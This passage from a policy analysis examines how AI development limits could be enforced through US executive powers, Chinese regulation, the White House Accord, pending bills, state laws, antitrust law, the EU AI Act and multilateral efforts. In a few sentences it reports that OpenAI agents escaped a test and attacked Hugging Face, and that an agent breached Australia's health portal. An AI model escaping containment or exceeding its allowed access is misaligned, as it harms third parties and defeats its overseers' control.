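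If a half-trained model counts as controlled technology, the department could require licences for every foreign employee who works on it. This would hurt American developers, which employ many foreign researchers, but their American staff could still finish the training run. The department might make the bolder argument that training a model able to help design biological weapons is an activity involving weapons of mass destruction. However, Congress gave it power over such activities to stop Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes, and a court would probably require much clearer wording in the statute before letting an agency shut down a large domestic industry.

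The president's emergency economic powers have a similar limit. They let him block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, so he might stop a foreign fund from paying for a data centre, but he would have little to block if a company trained on its own chips with American money. The Defense Production Act lets him put government orders ahead of a company's other work and demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

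The R Street Institute calls the Anthropic directive "the mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's June order had disclaimed. That fairly describes its effect on releases, because developers must now consider that the government might suspend a new model within days. But the directive gives Beijing nothing to rely on, because the government can withdraw the letter as quickly as it sent it, and Anthropic could keep training while the letter was in force.

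### From Party instruction to company in China

In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but the government may impose rules on companies before ratification. In December 1995, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a year before the legislature approved the treaty.

In China, an AI limit would probably start with an instruction from the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the Party's commission on cyberspace, and the commission's office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's main internet regulator. The same officials can therefore receive a Party decision and write the rule that carries it out. They don't have to wait for a new AI law. For example, the regulator and six other agencies issued the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI under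 existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

These rules already require a good deal of work from companies that offer AI to the public. To pass the security assessment, a company normally follows a national standard with numerical tests:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
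| Refusals of questions it should not answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |

Most of the listed risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass the review while being very good at hacking. But China has a working system of pre-release review, with staff and pass marks, which it could extend to dangerous capabilities. It would need a new rule to cover training that never leads to a public product.

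Outsiders can see only part of how China enforces these rules. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed registration, which included 346 services by the end of March 2025. It doesn't publish the assessments or name the companies that failed. Many orders are never published. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The order restricted an input to AI development, but outsiders couldn't read it, see when it expired or check who had an exception.

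American courts have struggled with unpublished Chinese orders before. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the price fixing, although China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer managed vitamin C exports. An appeals court accepted the ministry's account in 2016 and ordered the case dismissed. Two years later the Supreme Court revived the case, ruling that American judges don't have to treat a foreign government's description of its own law as conclusive. The appeals court ordered dismissal again in 2021. With an AI limit, Washington would worry that Beijing would claim to have given an order when it hadn't.

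The Chinese government could probably stop a training run with a phone call, which no American president can lawfully do, but it could also let the run resume the same way. To reassure Washington, it would have to publish the rule and let someone check the result, even though companies would obey its officials without a published rule.

### The White House Accord after its December meeting

The White House Accord shows how a promise made in front of a president can move towards becoming a rule without becoming one. It is simpler than a deal with China because its other parties are companies. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page accord on 29 September. It covers both training and deployment, and includes a request that companies watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Mascellino reported that Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding"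 and that AI companies should police themselves.

For two months the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, according to CNA:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models |
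| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement. The technical controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By the end of the year the companies have to provide only "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls, so the controls themselves may come much later.

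The deadlines help because a reporter or a senator will be able to ask Meta in February whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met, and Meta would be embarrassed not to answer. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak programme, since nobody has published what the minimum standards must contain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

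The auditor's task is also narrow. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends its controls to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, and they do, the auditor can give it a clean report. Companies don't have to send the auditor's report to the government or stop training if the report is bad.

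The Accord has no penalty of its own. If a signatory broke its public promises, the Federal Trade Commission would usually have to obtain an order against it for deceptive practices, and could seek fines only if the company then broke that order. Contracts that repeat the Accord's terms would bind only the companies that sign them. Congress would have to turn the terms into law to bind all developers, including any founded later. Even then, the law would require companies to monitor and audit their work but would not cap what they build.

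### Bills that Congress could pass

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Several narrower bills are also pending.

| Proposal | Main power | Stage in early December | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; bounds on capability growth | Discussion draft | Yes, if the regulator used its powers |
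| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | New Senate bill | Mainly limits release |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and outside audits | Revised House bill | Mainly limits release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a system | In committee | Only for systems already on offer |
| American AI Security Act | Security review before release | In committee | No; it delays release |
| Sanders–Casar bills | Halt above 10^25 operations | In committee | Yes |

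The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three broad bills with sponsors from both parties. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. An American government could use this power to match a Chinese limit without going back to Congress each time that limit changed.

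Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of

3^1.5 ≈ 5.2

before the main rules began. The centre's $15 million budget is another weakness, since the same small body would have to place evaluators in every frontier developer.

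The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the usual speed, 100,000 chips would take about a month to get there. The AI Kill Switch Act uses money instead, and covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that sum buys 40 million chip-hours, or

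4 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 operations

The two tests are therefore fairly close today. If rental prices halved, a company could use twice as much computing before the law applied under the money test, but the FRONTIER Act's number would not change.

The Kill Switch bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies to systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly ran on an unreleased model and escaped from a test.

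MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar proposal that would license the company as well as its models. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Jayapal has published a framework but has not introduced a bill.

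Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

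### California, New York and Illinois

U.S. states have acted sooner, mostly by requiring companies to disclose what they do. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, describe each new model's risks and report critical incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that follows its published framework can still train a model of any size.

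Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. It would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down completely, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure law, though companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

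Illinois has restricted some uses of AI, including therapy and discriminatory hiring, and its legislators have taken up bills that would make frontier developers hire outside auditors. An audit requirement would go further than California's law but wouldn't cap training.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden state laws in exchange for a federal duty of care and federal power to block model releases. The political bargain has changed since then. None of the three broad bills Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

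State laws could support an international limit. California's law covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its incident reports could give the US government information to share with China. But the US government couldn't promise China that California would keep the law, because the state legislature can repeal it without federal approval.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for Congress, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that regulators or private plaintiffs could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each promised to wait 90 days before building a successor, their customers would wait longer for better models than they would if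 the companies kept competing.

Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Regulators also remember companies that cooperated for worse reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled.

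Amodei asked in September for an antitrust exemption, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that he becomes suspicious when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

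Part of this dispute is about different kinds of cooperation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company needed no waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. He is probably right about sharing a new way to break a model's safeguards, since antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But a slowdown requires companies to coordinate the pace of development and the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether they may do either.

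Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. A favourable review would reduce the risk of prosecution but wouldn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Holland & Knight finds that existing joint research laws give only partial protection.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a voluntary agreement among American developers to slow down, but a much smaller one to a limit that the United States and China write into their own laws. If Congress imposed the slowdown, each company would be obeying the law on its own, and there would be no agreement among competitors for a court to condemn. Companies that dislike the rule would also have to follow it.

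### Five things an enforceable rule needs

When leaders announce an agreement, readers can check how close it is to binding a company by looking for five things. Here they are applied to the Accord, a law already in force and the strongest of the broad bills:

| What to look for | White House Accord | California's law | SAFE AI Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written text | Yes, two pages | Yes | Yes |
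| A named agency that can act | No; a task force follows progress | State emergency office and attorney general | Commerce Department |
| A duty that someone can measure | Dates, but no published standard | Yes, such as reporting incidents within 15 days | Yes, once the regulator sets the numbers |
| Access to evidence | An auditor whom the company hires | The company's own reports | Government evaluators inside the company |
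| A penalty | None of its own | Up to $1 million for a violation | Blocked releases and legal liability |

The military understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen doesn't even have a written text, VOA reported. A mutual limit on development would need all five in both countries. Each government would also have to be able to read the other's rule and see some proof that it had been applied.

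## Could a wider group of states set the limits?

Other governments can already make rules for American and Chinese AI companies that want to sell in their countries. The European Union does this by law, and in the autumn of 2026 other countries produced appeals, pledges and a plan for a compact. Many of these texts have many signatories but would change little about what a company may train.

| Effort | What it can require of a company | If the company refuses | United States and China |
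|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety tests, incident reports, access for officials | Fines, or removal from the EU market | Outside, but their companies must obey to sell there |
| Council of Europe convention | Whatever each member puts into its own law | Depends on that law | The US signed in 2024; China has not |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing | Nothing | Both are UN members |
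| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation | Nothing in the proposal | Nothing | China leads it |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Nothing; it asks for mandatory tests | Nothing | Neither signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Only what a company promised by signing | Embarrassment | Neither signed, though some American companies did |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Not yet written | Not yet written | Both belong to the G20 |

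### What Brussels can demand

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about the model while it is still being trained. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

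Officials can demand documents and evaluate the model themselves. They can order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. They can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.8 billion.

No other international body has power over frontier developers comparable to the EU's. But a company that meets its EU duties may train a model of any size. The duties also depend on the company putting the model on the EU market, so a model kept for the company's own researchers may fall outside them. OpenAI was keeping its research model for internal use when the model attacked Hugging Face.

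The threshold also affects companies unevenly. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold, so the law doesn't presume that it poses a systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a smaller model for other reasons, such as its number of users. Larger Chinese models would come under the rules even if their developers gave them away.

### The Council of Europe, the UN and Shanghai

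The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves most of the decisions about companies to its members. Each government must address the risks from private developers, but it can choose between applying the treaty's duties to them directly and taking other measures. Members must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. This requirement doesn't extend to training, and a government can meet it by considering a ban and deciding against one. The convention has no inspectors and doesn't cover national defence.

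The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss it. Neither can compel a company such as OpenAI to hand over documents. The panel could still help negotiators, because the United States and China would find it easier to agree on a capability threshold if scientists from both countries had already agreed on what the tests measure.

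China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to share technology, align standards and help developing countries. These aims will appeal to governments that fear losing access to American models, but they don't include inspecting companies such as Alibaba, so any limit on Chinese companies would still have to come from Beijing.

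### The red lines due by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted strong enforcement, and their examples of red lines included AI that copies itself without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons. Some politicians took up the idea. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords who had signed the appeal supporting it in a debate in January.

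By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The deadline was ambitious, since even the Montreal Protocol took four years to go from a first signal to a binding rule. Red lines are also harder to enforce than to announce. A company can't tell before training whether a model will be able to copy itself, so governments would have to define a test for that ability and say when the company must run it.

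The closest thing to a response came a year later, on 21 September 2026, when 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) prints it in full. The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text doesn't set those thresholds, create the institution or bind anyone.

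DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finnish President Alexander Stubb would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it comes under the UN. It also notes that the appeal doesn't call for stopping or slowing research. Even if governments adopted everything in it, a company could keep training as long as it tested its models before release.

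### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the next text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies as signatories. The companies listed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but none is Chinese. Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

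The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, build in ways to interrupt them and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). The liability promise may be the most useful, because a company that expects to pay for an accident abroad has a reason to prevent it, whatever its own government requires.

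For now these are promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the group's presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

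The compact itself doesn't exist yet. The fullest official text is a press release, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, which sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
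4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The release warns that AI able to build itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", but none of the four guardrails expressly forbids companies from building it. The first guardrail could amount to a ban if governments decided that people can't step in once a model is designing its successor. It could equally be read as requiring a stop button on a finished product. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of development. This suggests the stricter reading, but an official text would have to confirm it.

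Burnham has sympathisers, but the release names no government that supports the compact. In September, before Burnham announced his four guardrails, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he would be glad to see the British G20 presidency take up frontier AI because the G20 is more focused than the UN. The release says Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks, but it doesn't say they endorsed his plan.

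Little is likely to happen in Miami. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says that British officials expect to promote the guardrails in private there, with no separate session on technology. National negotiators would begin shaping the compact over the winter. Some in the British government have a two-stage plan, starting with technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

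Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Andrew Strait, who worked there until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years, according to enikos.gr. Burnham hopes to have the compact signed in November 2027, but *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he said waiting until then would be too slow.

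### Certifying countries instead of companies

A wider group of states could do more than issue statements if it attached trade penalties to its rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed such a system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI, check whether each country had the laws and regulators to enforce them, and certify countries rather than individual companies. Members would ban imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

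Aviation already works a little like this. In January 2014, American officials downgraded India's safety rating because they found fault with its aviation regulator. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained the rating in 2015, however well they maintained their own planes.

Suppose Germany, Canada, Japan and other countries adopt the scheme and require every member to license training runs above 10^25 operations. The United States has no such law, so it would fail certification, and OpenAI couldn't sell ChatGPT subscriptions in Germany even if it had excellent safeguards. OpenAI would have to persuade Congress to pass a licensing law, or move its training to a certified country, where it would need a licence.

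The scheme would affect DeepSeek differently because the company gives its models away. Germany could block DeepSeek's app, but it would also have to forbid German companies from downloading the models and running them on their own computers. The import ban would put more pressure on Chinese exporters. A carmaker that put DeepSeek's assistant in its cars could not sell them in Germany, and it might complain to Beijing or switch to a certified model. Customs officers can check a dashboard for an assistant, but they can't tell whether an engineer used DeepSeek to design the brakes.

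Certification has an advantage over separate deals with companies because it rewards governments for passing laws that also cover companies founded later. But it works only if its members make up a large market. If neither the United States nor China joined, the members would cut themselves off from most of the best AI, while the companies they excluded could still sell to everyone else.

### What could middle powers withhold?

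Middle powers, influential countries that are weaker than the United States or China, could also act without a certifying organisation. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that they get leverage from their national strengths and alliances. In AI, their main strengths are their customers and their place in the chip supply chain.

A coalition of states could get AI companies to accept mild rules if the companies earn enough from customers in its countries. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI earns $60 billion a year, including $15 billion in the coalition's countries. If the coalition required outside testing that cost $2 billion, OpenAI would pay, since leaving would cost more. If the coalition instead required a worldwide cap on training that cost OpenAI $25 billion in lost business elsewhere, OpenAI would leave. If DeepSeek earned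 $20 million in the same countries and the tests would cost it $50 million, it would leave rather than accept even the testing rule.

To limit development, the coalition would have to make market access depend on all the models a company trains, wherever it trains them. If it judged only the products on sale, OpenAI could sell a small model in Canada while training a much larger one in Texas. But enforcing a rule that covers training in Texas would require inspectors there, and the US government could refuse to admit them.

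Chips offer stronger leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. If all these countries stopped shipments, no American company could quickly replace what they supply.

Even so, an embargo would not stop a company from using the chips it already had. A million chips at the usual speed perform

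10^6 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^20 operations a second

and would reach 10^25 in about seven hours. The embargo would act on growth. If OpenAI had planned to double its million chips every year, it would have a quarter of the planned number after two years. That would matter a good deal to a company whose next model needed four times as much computing, but it would not enforce a cap at today's levels.

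DeepSeek has less to lose from such an embargo. American export controls already keep the best chips from it, and ASML has never delivered its most advanced machines to China. The coalition could still withhold memory, older machines and spare parts. It would have trouble offering DeepSeek more chips as a reward for restraint. ASML's machines and Nvidia's chips contain American technology, so Washington would have to agree.

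The countries that hold this leverage have not acted together. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (which is not a UN member) signed neither. Japan's prime minister joined the Paris meeting but stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on the United States for their defence, so cutting off its chip supply would be an enormous risk for them. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths.

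### If Washington and Beijing ignore the rules

The British broadcaster Andrew Marr writes in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause* that "control can't come from one country, certainly not this one." He adds that Britain would first need the United States and then China. Trump's position in September was that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

The objection holds for a cap on training, because no outside coalition could realistically impose one on either country. It applies less strongly to rules on testing, reporting and liability, because American companies want European customers even when the US president dislikes European rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures also gave reluctant countries a reason to join, though its members already included the biggest producers of the chemicals it restricted.

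A coalition could also develop and test standards that the United States and China could adopt if an accident persuaded them to act. That could save the two countries two years of arguing about definitions. Middle powers can do this work without anyone's permission, but they need access to the models to do it well.

### When companies withhold their models

Middle powers are most exposed in their access to models. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* says Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with companies' cooperation. Anthropic may have had little choice, because the White House, according to the Armenian site Mitk.am, had told it and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed they posed no threat to American systems. An unnamed person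 familiar with the British government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House.

The Commerce Department showed in June that it could cut off foreign users by directive. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5. A country whose hospitals or banks relied on the model would hesitate to provoke another directive.

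Companies also withhold products for their own reasons. In 2024 Meta kept some new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Apple released most of them in the EU the following spring. A company that withholds a product leaves customers to its competitors, so a large market can often wait for the release. A small country acting alone usually can't, which is a good reason for small countries to act as a bloc.

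Waiting has drawbacks even for a large bloc, though. Its companies may fall behind foreign competitors that use better models, and its testers learn less about the systems they are trying to regulate. A model can also harm a country that doesn't use it. The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's health portal could have done so even if OpenAI had no customers there.

### Sixty signatures and few duties

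A proposal that must satisfy more governments usually requires less of each. In February 2025, representatives of more than 100 countries met in Paris, and about 60 signed a statement that Olson calls vague in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*. The United States still refused to sign because it disliked regulation, and Britain refused because the statement had too little detail about how governance would work in practice.

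In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none used the language of competition or rivalry when discussing AI governance. He takes this as evidence that the group has protected cooperation from wider conflicts. But the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were non-binding, and governments can easily agree when they leave out the subjects that divide them. The declaration adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 went further on AI and development. The United States didn't attend that summit or join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

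Members also want different things from a compact. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, proposed a global AI compact in Johannesburg that would include human oversight and restrictions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said there that technology should be open source rather than exclusive (Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). A government worried about terrorists might want to stop companies from publishing powerful models, and India would have reason to object.

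One option is to start with a few states and let others join. At the UN in September, Burnham pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 used small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Six or seven countries could pass identical laws on testing and incident reports next year, so a company would face the same rules in each.

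This method can produce real duties, as it did with the bank rules that followed the crisis, which national regulators enforce. But it can be slow. Regulators agreed on the last major part of the bank rules in 2017, and the United States, Britain and the EU all missed the planned start in January 2023. A similar delay would leave a compute threshold badly out of date, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime.
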